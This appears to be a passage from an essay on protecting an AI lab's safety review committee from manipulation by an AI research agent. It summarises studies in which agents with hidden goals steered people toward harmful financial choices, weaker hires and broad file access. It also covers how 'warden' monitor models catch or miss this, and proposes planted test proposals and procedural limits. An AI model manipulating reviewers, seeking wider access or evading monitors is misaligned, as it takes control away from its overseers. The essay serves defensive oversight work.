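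Reviewers are unlikely to discover on their own that they are vulnerable to manipulation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed invented decisions with an AI agent. When the agent had a hidden goal, people moved towards a harmful option in about 60 per cent of financial decisions, compared with roughly a third when it had none. Yet 87 per cent of those who discussed financial decisions with the simpler of two manipulative agents called it helpful, and only 13 per cent mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive. The researchers hadn't asked about motives, so more people may have noticed something. A committee could therefore approve a series of misleading requests and still consider the agent helpful.

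### Planted proposals

A review board could give its members the experience Sagarin's participants had by mixing test proposals with the real ones. Someone outside the board, such as the company's security engineer, would write the test proposals and keep a sealed record of which were flawed. A flawed proposal might compare the agent's best month with the scientists' worst, leave out the time needed to set up the machines, or request a harmless-looking chemical that becomes dangerous when combined with one already in the store.

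The members would know that the company runs such tests, but not which proposals are tests. An AI model would argue for each planted proposal as persuasively as it could, because flaws are harder to see during a friendly discussion than when reading the proposal alone. After the vote, the engineer would stop any approved test before it reached the laboratory, then show the members what they had missed and which argument had persuaded them.

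Half of the planted proposals should be sound. If all of them were flawed, a committee member could get a perfect score by refusing everything, and the company would be training its committee to say no. The research agent shouldn't see the results, because they would show it which kinds of flaws get past the committee.

The best evidence for this idea comes from computer security, where some companies send their own staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The FTC Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group calls this approach promising. We can only infer that it would also work for a safety committee, whose decisions are slower and more complicated than deciding whether to click.

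A handful of planted proposals can teach reviewers something but can't measure their ability accurately. If a committee catches seven flaws out of ten, its true rate could plausibly be from about 35 to 93 per cent. If it catches 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 79 per cent, but a single committee would need years to judge that many proposals. Several companies could pool their results to learn how well such committees do in general.

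### An AI that watches the conversation

A second AI system can advise a reviewer during a conversation, when the reviewer may have forgotten earlier training. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this with an AI model they call a warden. The warden reads a person's conversation with another AI and sends the person a private note when it detects manipulation. It can't block messages or make the decision for the person, and it doesn't see the other model's private reasoning.

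The researchers recruited 120 people online and gave some of them a warden. Each person discussed four decisions with an AI. In two, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, and in the other two it gave honest help. The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent with one.

| Decision | The AI's hidden goal | Fall in its success with a warden (percentage points) |
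|---|---|---|
| Choosing an investment fund | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 |
| What a coding agent may access | All of the user's personal files | 39 |
| Choosing a business strategy | A bold plan with a probably worse payoff | 38 |
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 (not statistically significant) |

The warden also interfered with honest advice. People working with an honest AI made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often when they had a warden. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user. In the investment task, it sometimes treated advice to choose the fund with the best expected return as manipulation.

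Some of this reluctance to help honest agents may be acceptable. When an honest coding agent asked for access to a folder it needed, people with a warden were less willing to agree, but they typically offered something narrower, such as uploading particular files. The study counted this as a failure for the honest agent, but a safety committee might consider it a good outcome.

Whether a warden is worth having depends on how often the AI is dishonest. If m is the share of conversations with a dishonest AI, and wrongly agreeing does r times as much harm as wrongly refusing, the study's averages imply that a warden helps when

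35 × m × r > 8.6 × (1 − m).

If wrongly agreeing and wrongly refusing are equally harmful, the warden is worth using only if at least 20 per cent of conversations involve a dishonest AI. If only 10 per cent do, wrongly agreeing has to be more than about 2.2 times as harmful as wrongly refusing. A request for the chemical stores easily meets that condition, but a request to change the order of tonight's experiments probably doesn't. The company could therefore use the warden only for requests that would give the agent more control.

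### Can reviewers trust the warden?

The warden might share the faults of the system it watches. In the human experiment, both were Gemini models from Google. The adversary got its hidden goal from instructions that the warden never saw, so the warden had no reason to help it. If a model acquired such a goal in training, a closely related warden might have acquired it too, and might stay silent or support the request. The experiment did not test this case.

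Using a different developer's model should reduce the danger, though models from different developers may have similar blind spots because they learn from much of the same text. The warden doesn't have to be as capable as the research agent. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which an AI model played the decision-maker. Adversaries succeeded in 34.7 per cent of these without a warden, 13.5 per cent with a weak one and 10.8 per cent with one as capable as the adversary. However, the simulated people followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did.

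A warden that looks for manipulation can also miss an honest mistake. This one had instructions to watch for false urgency, claims of authority, inconsistencies and growing pressure. An agent that forgets to count cleaning time may show none of these. In the coin-flip trial, the agent argued honestly for defensible options, so a warden might have had nothing to report even though the agent was settling most of the analysts' choices.

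A conversation may also be unsafe even if the warden raises no alarm. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) found that AI detectors missed 73 per cent of manipulative assistants when they gave a yes-or-no answer, but 20 per cent when they gave a score from 0 to 10 and the researchers set a low threshold for suspicion. A company could ask its warden for a score too, though a low threshold may produce more false alarms.

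People in the warden experiment rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average, although most had little experience of similar systems. This is a concern if a reviewer relies on the warden instead of thinking for herself. It would help if each note gave a reason she could check. In the simulations, full explanations reduced the adversary's success by 23 percentage points more than a bare warning did. The company could also run its planted proposals with and without the warden to find out whether this committee makes better decisions with it.

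### Limiting what the agent can say

A simpler approach is for the company to require the agent to send reviewers every request in writing, with a maximum length. The evidence for this is indirect. In an experiment with live chats, AI systems lost their lead over coached debaters when researchers made the AI systems write shorter, slower messages, but this may not apply to written requests. A length limit could also leave the toxicologist time to check every claim.

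An agent can still mislead reviewers in a short request by leaving things out, and a strict length limit gives it an excuse to do so. The limit should therefore apply only to the agent's argument, and reviewers should keep full access to the instrument logs.

The company could also reduce the number of exchanges. In simulations by Pi and colleagues, users accepted a manipulative assistant's recommendation in 36 per cent of scenarios when the conversation had one extra turn and in 15 per cent when it didn't. The users were AI models, so this is weak evidence about people. Fewer exchanges also leave less room for follow-up questions, and a good one may be the quickest way to expose a mistake. The toxicologist could send her questions in writing, and every member could see the answers.

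Another option is for the committee to read a summary by someone who has never spoken to the agent. No study appears to have tested this directly. A summary would remove the agent's warmth and much of its skill with words, and its author would have no working relationship with the agent to protect. But the author could still find the written argument convincing and repeat its errors in a more neutral tone, which might make them more believable. Two people could write separate summaries, one from the agent's request and the other from the logs alone. The committee would then look closely at any points where the summaries disagreed.

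### Why procedure has to carry most of the weight

These measures help, but not enough for a company to rely on them where a mistake could kill someone. The warden more than halved the adversary's success rate, but the adversary still succeeded in three conversations out of ten. An agent that can try several times has a better chance than that. A lesson might lower its chances for a few months. Nobody knows whether the benefits of a lesson and a warden add up, or whether people with a warden pay less attention to what they have learned.

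A physical or procedural limit works even when all the reviewers have been completely deceived. If the machine holds only harmless materials, an agent that persuades all five committee members still can't use anything else that night.

But people can waive procedures, as the staff at Heartland did with the limit on wire transfers. Training can probably do the most good here. Teaching a director to recognise every misleading argument for ending sign-offs is difficult, particularly when some of the arguments may be right. It should be easier to teach him to treat an argument for skipping the waiting period as a reason to keep it, and to have him practise saying so in a planted test.
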